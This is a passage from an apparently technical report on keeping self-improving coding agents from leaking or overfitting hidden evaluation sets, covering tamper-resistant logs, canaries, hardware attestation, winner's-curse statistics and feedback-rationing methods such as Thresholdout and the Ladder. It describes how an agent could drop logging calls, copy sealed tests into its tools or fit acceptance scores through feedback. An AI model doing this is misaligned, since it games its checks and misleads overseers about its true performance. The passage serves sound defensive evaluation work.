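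In a self-improving system, the proposer often edits the same harness that writes the transcript. It could accidentally remove a logging call while tidying up its tools, and the next version's transcript would then omit some of its actions. The log therefore needs to come from software that the agent can't modify.

The proxy that Dai and colleagues used could also provide much better evidence about leakage. During a run, an LLM receives new information only through the messages sent to it. If every message passes through one outside proxy, the developers can search those messages for text from the hidden tasks. In the stricter test, the proxy was each run's only way out of its network, and no other outside connection succeeded in 84 runs. For a proposer, this setup is close to the mail gateway in Zhao's example. But a script could copy a hidden test into a new tool without the LLM ever reading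 it, so the developers would still need the record of file changes. A simple text search would also miss a paraphrased or encoded test.

### How independent is the evidence?

An outside log is more convincing if its keeper has no stake in the result. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three things: who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the audited system, and who could have tampered with the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three.

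| Evidence grade | Kind of evidence | Tampering that it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account | None |
| 1 | Logs that the provider controls | By the agent |
| 2 | Signed records in a Merkle tree with witnessed roots | Also by the operator or provider, after the record enters the tree |
| 3 | Records produced inside attested hardware | Also fabrication by the provider before that point |

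Suppose a second team at the developers' company asks an LLM from the same family as the coding agent to review logs on the company's server. The team gets 1 for control and 1 for evidence, but 0 for technology, because the reviewing model may miss the same things as the agent, so the audit's grade is 0. A fixed script that matches reads to authorised evaluations would get a better grade for technology because it shares no model with the agent, provided it doesn't depend on the agent's software for its data.

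These grades rest on an argument about what each arrangement could reveal. Ghanem and Al-Bander tried out the grades only in a mathematical model with values they chose, so the grades don't measure how many leaks an audit would find. Taking the minimum also assumes that a 2 in one respect is about as strong as a 2 in another. They acknowledge that the scale requires this and that they haven't proved it.

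They keep completeness out of the grades and ask for a separate statement of scope: whether the observation finished, what it covered, and what it excluded and why. Their example is a survey of 3,413 web addresses, in which 82 readings may have been partial. Of these, 74 had returned exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most that the instrument would read. A hash of such a reading would be valid but would describe only the start of the page. An access log needs a similar statement, such as that it covers one server for five days without interruption and excludes the nightly backup.

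### Testing the seal on purpose

Developers can plant material and try to steal it rather than wait for a leak to appear in the log. A canary is a unique string or file placed among the hidden tasks. If the string later appears in the proposer's notes, code or messages to the model, something has read the protected folder. A long random string practically never appears by chance, so one appearance is strong evidence of a leak, even if the access log has no record of it.

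The absence of a canary is much weaker evidence, because an agent could describe a test in its own words or copy the useful lines without the canary. Developers can make a canary harder to discard by building it into a task. For example, they could give one decoy test an expected answer that no correct program would produce, though they would have to exclude that test from the score.

Developers can test both the barrier and the log by deliberately trying to read the hidden files. They run a program under the proposer's account that tries to open the files directly, through another program, through a backup and over the network. Each attempt should fail and leave a log entry. If an attempt fails without leaving an entry, the barrier worked but the log has a gap. Developers could discover a problem like the one in RewardHackingAgents this way.

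The result also gives a rough idea of the log's coverage. If the log records all 20 of the developers' test attempts, it could still miss up to about 14% of such attempts, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 attempts, all of them logged. Both figures assume that a real leak would resemble the test attempts, but an agent might find a route that the developers never tried.

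EnvOS runs the agent under a separate account with restricted files and a fixed list of permitted web addresses. It then uses canaries and access attempts to test whether the agent's input stays separate from the evaluator's files and from evidence of future changes.

Such tests apply only to the configuration in which they run. EnvOS is a benchmark, not a self-improvement loop, and its agents complete tasks such as booking a clinic appointment without rewriting their own tools or building on earlier versions of themselves. In a loop, each accepted candidate may bring new tools and new places to store notes, so developers would have to repeat the tests whenever the agent changes. Kadu and colleagues also note that their records don't capture everything on the model provider's side.

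Separate tests of damaged records are a reason not to rely on simple log checks. Someone outside the main pipeline corrupted the archives of 39 runs. Simple checks caught four of these, while the full pipeline, which also compares observations, actions and the final state of the application, caught 25.

### What trusted hardware can attest to

A matching evaluator hash leaves open whether the computer really ran the files that someone hashed. Trusted execution environments can help with this. They are protected areas of a processor whose memory even the operating system can't read. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, explains how an outsider can check what such an area is running, a procedure called remote attestation:

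1. The outsider sends a fresh random number.
2. The processor measures the protected area by hashing the code and settings loaded at the start.
3. It signs a report that contains this measurement and the random number, with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
4. The outsider checks the signature, compares the measurement with an approved value, and confirms that the number is the one just sent, which rules out an old report.

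Bicakci proposes this for public agencies that use an LLM to help assess grant applications. The agency wants to keep its scoring rules secret but still let an appeals board check that it used them. The system signs a record that ties together the hash of the application, the measurement of the model and rubric, the time and the resulting scores. The developers of the coding agent could issue a similar record for each evaluation, certifying that the grader with the published hash gave this candidate a score of 362.

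Attestation might also make it easier to freeze a judge model that another company hosts. According to Bicakci, Microsoft's confidential inference service publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, software and system prompt. Customers could then check that the judge had not changed between rounds, without seeing its weights.

The most useful step against leakage would be to encrypt the acceptance set and give the key only to a protected area with the approved measurement. A copy of the encrypted files would then be useless to the proposer. The developers would still have to account for every earlier unencrypted copy, such as those on the task writers' laptops.

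The measurement covers the code only as it was at launch. If the candidate's program runs in the same protected area as the grader and alters it in memory, the change won't appear in the report. The two therefore still need separate environments. Like a hash, the report can't show that the grader is correct. Everyone who relies on the report also has to trust the processor's manufacturer. Even at Ghanem and Al-Bander's highest grade, an attacker who breaks the hardware's protection can forge evidence without detection.

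Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust the manufacturer. They show mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs. Bicakci thinks they currently require far too much computation for models with tens of billions of parameters. A grader that only runs ordinary tests needs much less computation than an LLM judge, but the developers would still have to prove that whole software projects ran correctly, 500 times for every candidate.

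## How does repeated selection overfit a holdout that nobody has read?

When a loop keeps the best-scoring versions, acceptance scores can rise above true performance even if the tasks stay sealed and the grader never changes, as the earlier example of ten useless edits showed. In simple cases, we can calculate the size of this gap.

### The luck of the winner

Suppose *k* candidates each have a true success rate of 70%. Each measured score is then 70% plus an error. The typical size of this error is the standard error *σ*, which is 2.05 points for 500 tasks. Assume for now that the errors are independent and normally distributed, and write them as *σZ*<sub>1</sub>, …, *σZ*<sub>k</sub>. If *M* is the largest of the *Z* values, the winner's score is too high by *σM*.

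For any positive number *λ*, e<sup>*λM*</sup> is one of the *k* terms e<sup>*λZ*<sub>j</sub></sup>, so it can't exceed their sum. Each term averages e<sup>*λ*²/2</sup>, a standard property of the normal distribution. Because the exponential function curves upwards, e<sup>*λ*E[*M*]</sup> is at most the average of e<sup>*λM*</sup>. Together these facts give

e<sup>*λ*E[*M*]</sup> ≤ *k* e<sup>*λ*²/2</sup>, and therefore E[*M*] ≤ (ln *k*)/*λ* + *λ*/2.

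The right-hand side is smallest when *λ* = √(2 ln *k*), where it equals √(2 ln *k*). So the winner's score exceeds its true score by at most *σ*√(2 ln *k*) on average. The actual excess approaches this value as *k* grows, but the formula somewhat overestimates it for realistic numbers of candidates.

| Equally good candidates | *σ*√(2 ln *k*) | More exact excess | Average winning score |
|---|---|---|---|
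| 10 | 4.4 points | 3.2 points | 73.2% |
| 100 | 6.2 points | 5.1 points | 75.1% |
| 1,000 | 7.6 points | 6.6 points | 76.6% |

Going from 100 candidates to 1,000 adds only 1.5 points to the excess, and using 2,000 tasks instead of 500 would halve the excess in every row.

Developers can therefore score a huge number of candidates accurately on a finite acceptance set if all the candidates are fixed in advance. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), a study of leaderboards for machine-learning competitions, gives the usual bound. The chance that at least one of *k* scores on *n* examples is wrong by more than *ε* is at most 2*k* e<sup>−2*ε*²*n*</sup>. If the developers want at most a 5% chance of any error above 10 percentage points, 500 tasks are enough for about 550 candidates, and 1,000 tasks for about 12 million.

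No formula can entirely remove the effect of luck. Suppose that 999 candidates have a true success rate of 50% and one has 51%. On 500 tasks, the luckiest of the 999 will score about 57%, so it is hard to tell from the scores which candidate is best. Blum and Hardt use a similar argument to prove that, with *k* candidates and *n* tasks, no method can guarantee an error below a constant multiple of √(ln *k*/*n*) when estimating the best candidate's true performance.

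### Why similar candidates inflate the score less

Assuming independent errors is usually too pessimistic for versions of one agent, because they solve and fail mostly the same tasks. If the set of tasks happens to be easy, all the versions benefit, so which one wins depends only on the tasks where they differ.

Suppose any two equally good versions get different results on a share *d* of the tasks. The difference between their scores then has a standard deviation of √(*d*/*n*). Two independent errors, each with a standard deviation of √(*d*/(2*n*)), would produce the same spread, so √(*d*/(2*n*)) replaces *σ*. The incumbent and the candidate with the file-viewing tool differed on 50 of 500 tasks, so *d* is 0.1 and the new *σ* is 1 point. The expected excess falls to about 1.5 points for 10 candidates, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. The excess would be zero if all the candidates always got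 the same results.

Even with the reduced figures, the best of 100 useless edits would beat an equally good incumbent by about 2.5 points on average, slightly more than the 2.4 points by which the file-viewing tool won.

Blum and Hardt saw shared luck in a real competition to predict the quality of photos. They repeatedly split the test data in two at random and compared the scores of the top 50 submissions on the two parts. In a given split, most of the 50 scored higher on the same part. Blum and Hardt attribute this to the best teams using related classifiers that failed on roughly the same photos.

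### The winner's curse

Statisticians call the inflation of a winning score the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, warns that the term doesn't specify which quantity the experimenter wants to know, and distinguishes three. Suppose three candidates have true success rates of 70%, 71% and 72%, and the 71% candidate wins with a measured 75%.

- The selected winner's curse is the gap between the winning score and the winner's own true rate, here 4 points.
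- The global winner's curse is the gap between the winning score and the best true rate available, here 3 points.
- Regret is the performance lost by choosing the wrong candidate, here 1 point.

The selected curse is the sum of the other two. Developers about to deploy the winner need to know the selected curse, because it is how far the winner's performance will fall short of the reported score.

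Someone who runs a search repeatedly may care less about one winner than about the search itself. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, therefore ask how well the returned version would do on fresh data, on average, if the same search ran again with the same budget. Once a search is over, their method, SIREN, freezes a shortlist of candidates and makes ten random splits of a separate pool of examples that the search never used. In each split, one half sets each candidate's weight, and the other half measures the weighted result. SIREN's confidence intervals hold only for a frozen shortlist and a separate pool, so they can't certify decisions made while a search is still running.

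The experiments used two prompt-search methods, eleven open-weight models, and the math and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Simply reporting the winner's score gave results averaging 1.0 to 3.1 points above SIREN's reference value, depending on the subject and search method.

Luck explains only part of this difference. The reference gives almost equal weight to every candidate on the shortlist. Between a prompt with 30% accuracy and one with 25%, for example, the first gets about 51% of the weight and the second 49%. A winner that really was better than the rest would therefore also score above the reference. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the difference partly reflects the choice of rule.

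Another of their comparisons isolates the effect of luck better. They chose the winner on half of the questions and scored it on the other half. The average score over ten splits was 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than the winner's score on the full set, for both subjects and both search methods. Part of the drop may come from choosing a worse winner, which will sometimes happen with half as many questions. But a bias of just under a point is plausible for short lists of similar prompts.

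### A majority vote among random guessers

So far, the candidates haven't depended on earlier results. When they do, the error can grow much faster, as a simple attack from *The Ladder* shows.

Take 1,000 yes/no questions whose answers come from coin flips, so that nobody can expect to get more than 50% right on new questions. An attacker submits *k* lists of random guesses and learns each list's score. The version that is easiest to analyse has three steps:

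1. Keep every list that scored above half.
2. Reverse every answer in the lists that scored below half, which turns a score of 48% into 52%.
3. Answer each question with the majority vote of all the lists.

| Random lists | Best single list | Majority vote | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 60% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% | 50% |

These figures come from counting each right answer as +1 and each wrong answer as −1. A random list's total on *n* questions is roughly normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation √*n*. The average absolute value of such a variable is √(2/*π*) times its standard deviation. Reversing the bad lists turns each negative total positive, so the average total becomes √(2*n*/*π*). With 1,000 questions, that is about 25 more right answers than wrong ones, or an average score of 51.3%.

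Spread over *n* questions, a total of √(2*n*/*π*) is an average of √(2/(*πn*)) per question. The sum of *k* independent votes on one question therefore has a mean of *k*√(2/(*πn*)) and a standard deviation close to √*k*. The majority is right when the sum is positive. Since the mean is √(2*k*/(*πn*)) standard deviations above zero, this happens with probability

Φ(√(2*k*/(*πn*))),

where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. For 1,000 questions, 100 lists give Φ(0.25) ≈ 0.60 and 1,000 lists give Φ(0.80) ≈ 0.79.

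Picking the best list uses only that list's chance agreement with the hidden answers, while voting combines the chance agreement of all the lists. When *k* is small compared with *n*, the vote's excess is about (1/*π*)√(*k*/*n*), so it grows with √*k*, rather than with √(ln *k*) as it does when picking the best list. An attacker who only picked the best single list would need billions of lists to reach 60%. Adding questions gives limited protection, because a vote over as many lists as questions scores about 79% however many questions there are.

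Blum and Hardt's version drops the bad lists instead of reversing them. This halves the number of votes and lowers the scores to about 57% and 71%, but the excess still grows in proportion to √(*k*/*n*). They also simulated the attack on 12,000 random labels, of which only 4,000 counted towards the leaderboard, and the attacker didn't need to know which ones. The final submission did far better than chance on those 4,000 but no better than chance on the other 8,000. The bias stayed small on their alternative leaderboard, which reveals a new score only after a clear improvement.

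The attacker never reads a hidden answer and only needs to know whether each list scored above or below 50%. The attack is not very adaptive, because the attacker can fix all the random lists in advance and only the final submission depends on the results.

### The same mistake without an attacker

An honest analyst can do something very similar by accident. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 numerical attributes and a yes/no label. The attributes and labels were all random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

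The analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label on the training data, then checked each correlation on the holdout and kept an attribute only if both correlations had the same sign and were reasonably strong. The classifier then combined the 500 attributes with the strongest training correlations. It scored over 63% on both the training data and the holdout, which seemed to confirm the result, but its accuracy on fresh data was about 50%.

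The check caused the overfitting because each attribute that passed it correlated slightly with the holdout's labels by chance, and the classifier added up 500 of these correlations. The arithmetic is the same as for the majority vote, except that the strength requirement removed the weakest correlations. Those that remained averaged 1.53 standard errors in size, instead of √(2/*π*), or 0.80. The formula then gives Φ(1.53 × √(500/10,000)), or about 63%, which matches the simulation.

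The quantity inside Φ also appears in the group's earlier paper, *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015). In its example, an analyst looks for a pattern in *d* attributes that are pure noise. The analyst checks whether each attribute's average over *n* examples is positive or negative, then combines the signs into one model. The paper shows that the model's apparent strength averages √(2*d*/(*πn*)), although its true strength is zero.

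A coding agent could make this mistake with its prompt. Suppose it tests 100 unrelated sentences one at a time, learns the score for each and merges all those that beat the current prompt. If none of the sentences helps in general, it keeps those that happened to suit some of the 500 hidden tasks, and the merged prompt may suit even more of them. The overfitting would probably be weaker than in the simulations, because the effects of sentences in a prompt don't add up as neatly as votes.

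### Three sources of false promotion

Sun and colleagues divide the causes of false promotions in self-improvement loops into three categories. The examples in the table assume that every candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent and that any two versions differ on 50 of the 500 tasks.

| Source | Example | Would fresh tasks in every round remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Selection within a round | The best of eight candidates scores about 1.4 points too high on average | No |
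| Repeated testing | A test with a 5% error rate makes at least one false promotion in 20 independent rounds with a probability of 64% | No |
| Dependence on earlier results | The agent merges edits that were lucky on the same tasks before | Yes |

Standard statistical corrections for selection and repeated testing require stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. They assume that each candidate is independent of the tasks used to score it. A merged prompt isn't independent, because the agent built it from results on those tasks. If the developers count it as one more comparison, they ignore the 100 earlier results that shaped it.

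The sources can also reinforce one another over a long run. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) describes an acceptance rule that keeps accepting lucky results because it compares a candidate's noisy score with the current version's. If a single selection is hardly better than chance, most of the gain that the loop records should disappear under careful evaluation of the final version. In experiments where all runs began with the same version, the final versions still differed in true quality, with a standard deviation of about 2 to 5 points after correction for measurement noise.

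It is hard to tell how much each source contributes in practice. Sun and colleagues tested a rule that corrected for selection and repeated testing but not for dependence on earlier results. Across 60 runs, it made more than 200 promotions and none were false, so these runs contain no clear case in which dependence alone caused a false promotion. But the rule was so strict that it would have blocked most weak candidates whatever the reason for their high scores.

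### Limits on every evaluation procedure

The majority vote works when the evaluator reports exact scores. The evaluator could add noise to the scores or round them, but two results from 2014 show the limits of any such method.

Both use the same model. An evaluator holds *n* random examples from a larger population. An analyst asks it questions of the form "what share of the whole population has this property?", and may base each question on the earlier answers. For the coding agent, the property could be that a certain candidate can fix the bug. The evaluator can compute its answers by any method, but they must be close to the truth for the whole population, not just for its *n* examples.

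The number of questions that plain averages can answer accurately grows exponentially with *n* if the analyst fixes all the questions in advance, but only in proportion to *n* if the questions can depend on earlier answers. Dwork and colleagues showed that an efficient evaluator can raise the second number to about *n*² by adding random noise to each answer.

*Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that no efficient evaluator with a holdout of *n* examples can stay accurate for slightly more than *n*³ adaptive questions. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered this limit to a constant times *n*², which is close to the number an evaluator can answer accurately by adding noise to its answers. For 500 examples, *n*² is 250,000 and *n*³ is 125 million, but neither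 number is a usable budget because the theorems leave out constant factors.

The proofs make four main assumptions:

- One-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them.
- The evaluator is efficient, meaning that its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n* and of the number of bits in an example.
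- Examples are complex enough that *n* of them can't cover most of the possibilities.
- The analyst knows the population, though not which examples the evaluator holds.

If each example has on the order of *n*² bits, Steinke and Ullman's limit holds without the first two assumptions, even for an evaluator with unlimited computing power.

The proofs show how an analyst could work out the contents of a sealed set from the answers alone. They use fingerprinting codes, which mathematicians invented to trace pirated films. A studio marks each customer's copy with a different pattern, so that even if several customers combine their copies, the marks in the pirated version identify at least one of them. In the proofs, the hidden examples correspond to the customers and the evaluator's answers to the pirated film. Any evaluator that answers accurately must use its examples, and a carefully designed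 series of questions reveals which ones it used.

In Hardt and Ullman's version, about *n*² questions reveal one example. The analyst then excludes that example from later questions and repeats the process until only a few are left unknown. Encryption keeps the evaluator from learning anything useful from the questions. Once the analyst knows nearly all the examples, they can easily ask about a property that is common among them and rare in the population. Steinke and Ullman use an interactive code that finds all the examples with fewer questions.

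### What to expect from an ordinary proposer

These theorems show that some analyst can defeat any efficient evaluator on a specially constructed population. Developers therefore can't promise accurate scores to every possible proposer for an unlimited number of rounds unless they limit the feedback or bring in new tasks. But the theorems give little indication of whether a particular agent will overfit in a typical run.

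Unlike that analyst, an ordinary coding agent submits programs intended to work, not encrypted questions designed to identify hidden examples. A run has hundreds or thousands of evaluations, far fewer than 250,000. The agent also doesn't know the full population of bugs, though this protects the holdout less if the developers drew their hidden tasks from a public collection. The complexity of the examples doesn't protect the holdout, since a software repository easily contains more than 250,000 bits.

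Overfitting also depends on how people use the holdout. Blum and Hardt suggest that it is sometimes mild because analysts look only for a clear improvement over their previous best, so small random differences have little influence on what they try next. Dwork and colleagues point out that one of their methods uses up its budget only when overfitting occurs, so it may last much longer with an analyst who isn't trying to defeat it. Sun and colleagues note that studies of real benchmarks have often found less overfitting than worst-case theory allows.

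This gives some reassurance about the extreme cases, but much less about errors of a few points. The majority vote needs no cryptography or knowledge of the population, and it gained 10 points with 100 evaluations. The analyst with the 10,000 attributes gained 13 points while trying to be careful. An agent that receives a score for every candidate and merges whatever scored well follows much the same procedure, whether or not it intends to exploit the acceptance set.

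## How much may the proposer learn from each evaluation?

An agent that can't read the acceptance set can fit it only through feedback from evaluations, so developers can ration that feedback. The less each evaluation reveals, the more candidates they can reliably judge on the same tasks.

### Counting what the agent could submit

Suppose the coding agent receives one word per round, "accepted" or "rejected". Its first candidate depends on no feedback. Its second depends on one word, so there are two possibilities. There are four for the third candidate and 512 for the tenth. Over ten rounds, the agent submits ten candidates from a list of 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 possible ones.

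An LLM also makes random choices, but we can imagine drawing all the random numbers before the run. The agent then always responds to the same feedback in the same way, so the list of 1,023 candidates is fixed before anyone draws the hidden tasks. The earlier bound for candidates fixed in advance therefore covers the whole list, even though the agent adapts to its results.

That bound adds up the candidates' separate chances of a score that is wrong by more than *ε*, a step called a union bound. For *M* candidates and *n* tasks, the sum is at most 2*M*e<sup>−2*ε*²*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to *δ* and solving for *ε* gives the description-length bound. With probability at least 1 − *δ*,

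|measured error − true error| ≤ √(ln(2*M*/*δ*)/(2*n*)).

- The measured error is the share of acceptance tasks that a candidate fails. The true error is the share it would fail among all the tasks from which the developers drew that set.
- *n* is the number of acceptance tasks, which must be independent random draws.
- *M* is the number of different forms that the feedback can take, each of which leads to one candidate. The developers must fix the possible forms before they see any results.
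- *δ* is the probability of failure that the developers will tolerate, such as 0.05.

The name comes from the fact that log<sub>2</sub> *M* bits are enough to describe the feedback. Dwork and colleagues proved more generally that if a mistake has a probability of at most *β* for every fixed piece of feedback, its probability is at most *Mβ* when the feedback depends on the data.

The table applies the bound to the version in use after ten rounds, with 500 tasks and *δ* = 0.05.

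| Feedback after each round | Possible forms per round | Bound after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no selection | 1 | 6.1 points |
| "Accepted" or "rejected" | 2 | 10.3 points |
| Exact score | 501 | 25.7 points |
| Pass or fail on every task | 2<sup>500</sup> | No useful limit |

These are worst-case limits, and typical errors are smaller. Even for a single candidate fixed in advance, the bound is 6.1 points, but the measured score will usually be within 4 points of the true score.

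Under this bound, each extra bit of feedback requires another 139 tasks to keep the limit at 5 points, because it doubles *M*, which adds ln 2/(2 × 0.05²) to the required *n*. A score with 501 possible values requires about 1,240 additional tasks.

If the developers reuse the same tasks every round and give one-word feedback, they need about 2,100 tasks to keep all ten candidates' scores within 5 points of the truth with 95% probability. With a fresh set for every round, they would need about 1,200 tasks per round, or 12,000 in total.

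### Thresholdout: answer from the development set when possible

An agent can score its own candidates on the development set, so repeating those scores reveals nothing about the hidden tasks. Thresholdout, an algorithm by Dwork and colleagues, uses this to avoid spending the budget on candidates that do about equally well on both sets. The developers choose a threshold *T*, a noise level *σ* and a budget *B*, and add random noise to the threshold. For each candidate, the algorithm then does the following:

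1. It computes the candidate's score on the development set and on the acceptance set.
2. It compares the difference between the two scores with the noisy threshold, after adding fresh noise.
3. If the difference is within the threshold, it returns the development score.
4. If the difference is larger, it returns the acceptance score plus noise, draws new noise for the threshold and reduces *B* by one.
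5. When *B* reaches zero, it stops answering.

With a threshold of 4 points, the proposer would usually receive a score of 80% for a candidate that scores 80% on the development set and 78% on the acceptance set. For a candidate that scores 90% and 72%, the proposer would receive a score near 72% and use one unit of budget.

The proof that this works relies on differential privacy, which researchers originally defined to protect individuals in a database. A randomised algorithm is *ε*-differentially private if replacing any one example changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e<sup>*ε*</sup>. (This *ε* measures privacy, not the error in the earlier formula.) Replacing one of *n* tasks moves an average score by at most 1/*n*, and enough noise can hide that change. Thresholdout is differentially private with *ε* = 2*B*/(*σn*).

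Differential privacy is useful against a proposer that adapts because privacy losses from successive answers add up, so the developers can limit the total in advance. Nothing the proposer does with the answers can reduce the privacy, so the guarantee holds whatever strategy it uses. Because the feedback hardly depends on any single task, the proposer can't fit its candidate to individual tasks. If *ε* is at most *τ*, the chance that a candidate's acceptance score is wrong by more than *τ* is at most 6e<sup>−*τ*²*n*</sup>, compared with 2e<sup>−2*τ*²*n*</sup> for a candidate fixed in advance.

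In theory, Thresholdout can answer a number of queries exponential in *n*, as long as the number of large disagreements grows more slowly than *n*². In practice, 500 tasks are far too few for the guarantee. For *τ* = 0.1, the formula gives a 4% chance of an error above 10 points, but even a budget of one disagreement requires *σ* = 0.04. The noise in the threshold comparison then has a scale of up to 4*σ*, or 16 points, which would hide nearly any realistic improvement. The theorem that covers the complete algorithm requires even more data: about 1.4 million acceptance examples to answer 100 queries within 10 points with 95% probability, on a budget of one disagreement.

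Dwork and colleagues got good results with much looser settings than their proof requires. They repeated the simulation in which 500 useless attributes seemed to give 63% accuracy, but used Thresholdout to check the attributes on the 10,000 holdout examples. The threshold was 0.04 and the noise setting was 0.01. Over 100 runs, there was essentially no overfitting to the holdout, and the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 points of the true 50%.

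In a second simulation, 20 of the 10,000 attributes carried a weak real signal. A classifier that used only those 20 would be correct about 61% of the time. The analyst still found a good classifier with Thresholdout, so the noise it adds hadn't hidden the signal.

Thresholdout also performed much better in later tests than its theoretical guarantees. Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, let a simulated analyst ask up to 40,000 questions, some of which combined earlier ones to cause as much error as possible. With more than 5,000 examples, Thresholdout answered all 40,000 with errors below 10 points, although its best proven bounds guaranteed nothing useful at these sizes. The researchers had tuned its settings for this analyst, so another analyst might cause larger errors.

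They also proposed Guess and Check, a method that gives a guarantee without relying on the worst case. Any algorithm may guess an answer and a margin of error from one part of the data, and a separate holdout then checks the guess. If the guess passes, the analyst receives it unchanged. If it fails, the analyst receives a rounded answer from the holdout, and later checks become stricter because the number of possible histories has grown. For this analyst, the method outperformed simple data splitting with about 2,000 or more examples.

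Thresholdout may suit a coding agent less well than these simulated analysts. The agent fits its tools to the practice tasks, so most candidates may do much better on those tasks than on hidden ones, and each candidate that does would use up some of the budget. Dwork and colleagues note that the first estimate can come from any source, so the developers could replace the development score with one from a second set that the agent hasn't studied.

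### The Ladder: a new score only for a clear improvement

An acceptance loop doesn't need an accurate score for every failed candidate. It mainly needs to know how good the best version is. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for this purpose, and their limited goal lets it avoid the theorems that rule out accurate answers to unlimited adaptive questions. Given a step size *η*, the Ladder handles each submission as follows:

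1. Compute its score on the hidden examples.
2. If the score beats the last published best by more than *η*, round it to the nearest multiple of *η* and publish it as the new best.
3. Otherwise, return the old best score again.

Suppose the published best is 70% and the step is 2 points.

| Candidate's score | Ladder's answer |
|---|---|
| 71.6% | 70% |
| 72.4% | 72% |
| 73.8% | 72% |
| 74.6% | 74% |

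The agent can't tell that the third candidate did better than the second. The published score rises by at least 2 points each time it changes, so it can change at most 14 times, however many candidates the agent submits. The agent learns only when the score changed and what each new score was.

Blum and Hardt count these histories and apply the same union bound. With a suitable step, the error for *k* submissions scored on *n* tasks is at most on the order of (ln(*kn*)/*n*)<sup>1/3</sup>. The number of submissions matters little because it appears only inside the logarithm. But because of the cube root, halving the guaranteed error takes about eight times as many tasks, compared with four times as many for a candidate fixed in advance.

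Choosing a good step size before a competition is difficult, so Blum and Hardt also describe a version that sets its own. It compares the new submission with the best one on each example and publishes the new score if the average improvement exceeds one standard error. For the file-viewing tool, that standard error is about 1.4 points, so a lead of 2.4 points would be enough. Blum and Hardt call this test a heuristic. It is much weaker than a usual significance test, and it ignores repeated testing and adaptation.

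This version held up well against the majority-vote attack, even when the adapted attack combined all the submissions that had raised the published score. Each new record makes the next one harder to reach by luck, so the number of successful random guesses grows only with ln *k*, which left the attacker few useful votes to combine.

The Ladder would have done little harm to honest competitors. When Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions from 200 teams in the photo-quality competition through it, the rankings were very close to the originals. A few places in the top ten changed, but the differences were not statistically significant.

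### One bit per candidate

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested a stricter version on AI research agents. Their one-bit ladder never publishes a score:

1. Before the run, the developers fix the maximum number of queries and the maximum number of improvements.
2. The evaluator scores each model on the acceptance set.
3. If the model beats the best one so far, it becomes the new best and the agent receives "improved".
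4. If it doesn't, the agent receives "not improved".
5. The run ends when it reaches either maximum.

Limiting the number of improvements reduces the number of possible histories. Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 queries and seven improvements. The first model always counts as an improvement because there is no earlier model to beat. The other six improvements can occur at any of the remaining 49 queries, which gives 13,983,816 possible arrangements. The table uses their equal division of a 5% failure probability among the seven improvements and adds figures for 500 tasks.

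| Improvement | Possible histories | Bound with 5,000 examples | Bound with 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2.4 points | 7.5 points |
| Third | 1,176 | 3.6 points | 11.3 points |
| Fifth | 211,876 | 4.2 points | 13.4 points |
| Seventh | 13,983,816 | 4.7 points | 14.9 points |

With 5,000 examples, 14 million possible histories add only 2.3 points to the bound, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of histories. If the agent received the exact score after each of the 50 queries, the same calculation would give about 21 points.

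Others use similar counts to decide which changes to accept. Sun and colleagues divide their error budget among all possible histories of decisions, and *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026) counts the histories that could lead to each accepted change in a coding agent's skills. A loop that starts with an incumbent has slightly more possible histories because it can also reject the first candidate. In such a loop, seven acceptances in 50 rounds can occur in about 100 million ways, which raises the last bound for 5,000 examples from 4.7 to 4.9 points.

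In the experiments, agents based on Claude Opus repeatedly edited a training script, trained a model and asked for feedback. The eight tasks included predicting income from census data, classifying images and training a small language model. Bertran and colleagues ran each task three times with numerical scores and three times with one-bit feedback, then compared the resulting models on held-out examples that the agents had received no information about. On all eight tasks, the agents with one-bit feedback did as well as those with numerical scores or slightly better.

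The experiment had only three runs per condition, so it could have missed a small loss. It is evidence that one bit was enough to guide the search, but not that it prevented overfitting, because the agents with full scores also showed no clear overfitting. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the agents mostly chose among quite different training methods, whose effects were large enough to show up in a yes-or-no answer. A series of small edits to a mature coding agent might be harder to guide this way.

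The guarantee requires each example's error to lie between 0 and 1, so it covers only the five classification tasks. For these, Bertran and colleagues used a sharper bound, which is tighter when accuracy is far from 50%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the final model scored about 94% on 5,000 examples, and the bound placed its true accuracy between 2.5 points below that score and 2.0 points above it. Across the five tasks, the intervals' half-widths ranged from 0.6 to 2.5 points, and acceptance and held-out scores differed by at most 1.9 points. Some later intervals lay entirely above earlier ones, which certifies that those agents made real progress.

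The one-bit ladder can still promote a model that is no better, because it counts a one-example lead as an improvement. The bound limits how far a model's score can be from its true value, but a limit of several points is too loose to confirm a one-point gain.

### What coarse feedback hides

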